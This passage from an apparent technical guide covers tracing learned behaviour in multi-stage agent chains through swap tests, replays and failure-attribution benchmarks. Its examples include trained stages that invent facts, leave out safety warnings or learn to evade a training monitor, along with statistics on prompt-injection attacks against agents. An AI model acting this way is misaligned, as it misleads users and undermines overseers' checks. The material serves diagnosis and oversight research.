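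$$E_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(p_{10}-p_{00})+(p_{11}-p_{01})\bigr],\quad E_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(p_{01}-p_{00})+(p_{11}-p_{10})\bigr],\quad I = p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00}.$$

The two average effects add up to the full 30-point rise from 5% to 35%, as Shapley values would, and the planner accounts for 27 of those points.

The check used to count the behaviour must not have been used in training, because the new stages may have learned to evade it. In the invented-note example, training with the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ raises inventions from 10% of notes to 22%. But the training monitor would flag 8.2% of answers before training and 2.4% afterwards, so a swap test that relied on it would make the new planner appear to reduce the behaviour. Comparing each answer with the source documents would avoid this problem. If a check misses a fifth of cases in every combination, all the measured effects shrink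 by a fifth and their proportions stay the same, but if it misses more cases when the new writer is used, it understates the writer's effect.

The developer can also run the check on the plans themselves. Each plan exists before the writer acts, so the rate of the behaviour in the plans cannot depend on which writer follows. A clear difference between the two columns would mean there is a mistake in the set-up.

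A ten-stage chain has 1,024 combinations of old and new versions, but a test doesn't have to run them all equally often. If a coin flip picks the old or new version of each stage in each run, about half the runs contain the new version of any given stage, and every run helps to estimate every stage's average effect. The test also works when one model plays all the roles, because the developer can load the old weights for one role and the new weights for another. In that case, some of the change in how the model plays the planner may have come from training on the writer's messages.

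Each swap test covers only one trained chain. Another training run with the same credit method might put the behaviour in a different stage, so comparing credit methods would require testing several trained chains per method.

### How many runs a swap test needs

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance that a difference will be significant at the 5% level. The standard error then has to be no more than the difference divided by 2.8. The variance of a rate $p$ measured over $n$ runs is $p(1-p)/n$, which gives these approximate numbers for the example:

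| Comparison | Difference in points | Runs per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's average effect | 27 | 15 |
| New planner against old, with the old writer | 25 | 33 |
| Writer's average effect | 3 | 1,200 |
| New writer against old, with the new planner | 5 | 1,400 |
| Interaction | 4 | 2,700 |
| New writer against old, with the old planner | 1 | 8,200 |

The formula is imprecise for the smallest numbers, and most developers would do more than 15 runs. With 200 runs per combination, the 95% intervals would be about ±5 points for each average effect and ±10 for the interaction. Those intervals are narrow enough to identify the planner as the main carrier of the behaviour, but too wide to show whether the writer contributes anything.

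Using the same questions in all four combinations keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison. There should also be many questions, since even a thousand runs on ten questions give little evidence about behaviour on other questions. The old and new writers can work from the same plans, which halves the number of plans needed and keeps random variation between plans from affecting the comparison between writers.

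### New stages with old partners

Each of the two mixed chains combines models that were not trained together. The old writer was not trained on the new planner's plans, so its response to them may not resemble that of either the original chain or the trained one.

A behaviour may nearly disappear when either stage is replaced with its old version. Suppose the new planner writes "keep it clean", and the new writer has learned to leave out warnings when it reads those words. The old writer takes them as advice about tone. Warnings might then be left out 5% of the time with both old stages, 6% with either new stage alone, and 35% with both new stages. Each stage has an average effect of 15 points, but the interaction is 28 points. The behaviour depends on the pair, so it would be wrong to say that each stage carries half of it.

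A mismatch can also create behaviour that the trained chain doesn't have. If the old writer can't follow the new planner's format, it may fill the gaps with invented facts. A sharp fall in the mixed chain's ordinary task score would suggest this, as would a rate of the behaviour that is high in a mixed chain but low when both stages are new.

*The Replay Gap* (2026) measures how quickly an agent's sequence of actions changes when a different model takes over partway through, with matched controls to show how much runs vary anyway. The first action after an early switch differed in 73.9% of cases when switching in one direction and 76.7% in the other, compared with 35.2% and 5.6% in the controls. Scoring the new model on the recorded run would therefore have meant judging 92–97% of its later decisions in situations that did not arise in its own run. For the same reason, the writer in a swap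 test has to write a new answer to every new plan.

### Replaying one run

A swap test measures how often a behaviour occurs. To investigate why one particular answer left out a warning, a developer can replay that run with one message changed, as C3 does to estimate credit during training.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that any claim about what caused an agent's behaviour should rest on a test of this kind, because someone reading a finished transcript can't tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. In one collection of attacks on agents they examined, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the tasks with a known route delivered the attack that way. The high share among successful attacks therefore doesn't show that agents are especially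 vulnerable to such responses.

They describe four kinds of change to an agent's history. Applied to the sleeping-pill plan, they would be:

- **Repair:** delete the instruction to leave out the risk of dependence, and see whether the warning returns.
- **Change of source:** keep the plan word for word but present it as coming from the user.
- **Placebo:** replace the plan with neutral text of the same length.
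- **Injection:** add the instruction to a plan from a run that included the warning.

In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

Every such test needs a control that reruns the chain with nothing changed. If 70% of unchanged reruns contain the warning, then finding it in a single rerun after a repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked.

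### What recorded text cannot restore

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how faithfully saved states reproduce a run, using 24 states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. They restored five copies of each state, and the copies always matched one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position made all 24 match the original run.

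The final grade was the same in every case, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. A swap test needs only average rates, so new random draws are harmless as long as they are independent. But five copies that share one sequence repeat a single draw, and counting them as five would overstate the precision.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar gaps in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. In four cases, the stored data differed even though the visible outputs and verdicts matched. In one of these cases, the same call to an app returned the same response but made different changes to the database.

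Outside systems, such as a real shopping basket, are harder to restore. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) recommends isolating live services and irreversible actions or replacing them with an emulator. Playing back recorded responses works only while the agent makes the same requests. As *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out, a replay needs a rule for requests that aren't in the record, and a changed plan is likely to produce such requests.

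Damage from an earlier error may also remain after the text has been corrected. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark of successive bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code was reset to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they had to work with the code left by earlier fixes. Correcting the message that led to a bad fix without undoing the fix would create a situation that no real run could reach.

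Small numerical differences remain even when a run consists only of text. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on which other requests the computer is processing. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how this affects the credit given to single tokens. It cut solutions to school math problems at tokens where the model had nearly chosen a different one. It then finished each solution several times from each of the two tokens and took the difference in accuracy as the token's credit.

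In the main experiment, resuming twice from the model's stored internal state gave credits with different signs (positive, zero or negative) in 15.1% of cases. Feeding the same text back in as a new prompt gave a different sign from the first result in 33.8%. Across six set-ups, signs differed 14 to 28 percentage points more often with the new prompt than with the second resume. Most changes were to or from zero, and the errors roughly averaged out. When Matteson used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all the differences disappeared.

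These results matter less at the boundary between two stages. In the original run, the writer also read the plan as a new prompt, so a replay that starts there loses no stored state. Identical repeats can still vary, and this variation affected 9–23% of Matteson's credits. Over hundreds of runs it should shift a rate very little, but it can easily change the verdict on a single run. Developers who use a model through another company's service can't remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most likely next token. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact replay only for a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

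### Asking a language model who was responsible

Replays take compute, so many developers would prefer to give the transcript to a language model and ask which agent caused the failure. The usual test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Each run is labelled with its decisive step (the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed) and the agent that took it. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error.

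*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on both benchmarks with three recent models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Its own method maps which steps used information from which others, traces how suspicious steps affected later ones, and then has the model choose. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models, in per cent. The *Who&When Pro* figures cover a sample of 300 text runs, 89 of which count towards agent accuracy.

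| Method | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | *Who&When Pro*, agent | *Who&When Pro*, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript in one prompt | 62.0–62.5 | 14.7–17.9 | 67.4–71.9 | 68.3–71.7 |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3 | 48.9–52.7 | 75.3–85.4 | 76.3–80.3 |

Even the best method identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the natural failures. Inserted errors are much easier to find. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports results for both kinds of failure in the same system, Magentic-One. With the whole transcript in one prompt, their model identified the responsible agent in 50.0% of natural failures and 80.4% of inserted ones. The tasks differed too, but a mistake inserted into a run that was going well probably stands out more. In 636 of 811 runs from this system, the benchmark's records revealed which step had been inserted. Guo and colleagues removed that information before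 testing, and scores from tests that kept it could be too high.

The part of *BLADE* most like a chain covers 81 failed runs of MetaGPT, a pipeline of agents with different roles. A single prompt identified the responsible agent in 46.9% of these runs. Guo and colleagues' method, which checks how each agent used the information it received, reached 65.4%, two runs more than the best competing method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single prompt, which required the model to name the agent and the step separately. The model found the right step in 54.3% of runs, so looking up which agent wrote that step would have identified the right agent at least that often.

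A model that identifies the stage at fault with about 65% accuracy can badly misstate each stage's share of the failures, even over many runs. Suppose the planner in a two-stage chain causes 90% of the failures, and the judge identifies the right stage 65% of the time whichever stage is at fault. The judge would attribute only 62% of failures to the planner. A developer who knew the judge's error rates could correct for this, but measuring them requires replays or careful human labels.

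The labels are open to dispute. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that accepts several expert views of the same failure, because a single label can hide ambiguity. The usual definition also skews blame towards upstream stages. If the planner tells the writer to leave out a warning and the writer complies, correcting either message would fix the answer, but the failure is attributed to the planner because its message came first.

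These benchmarks contain only failed runs. An answer that hides an invented fact and earns a high grade would count as a success and be excluded, so the scores give little indication of how often a model would trace such behaviour to the right stage.
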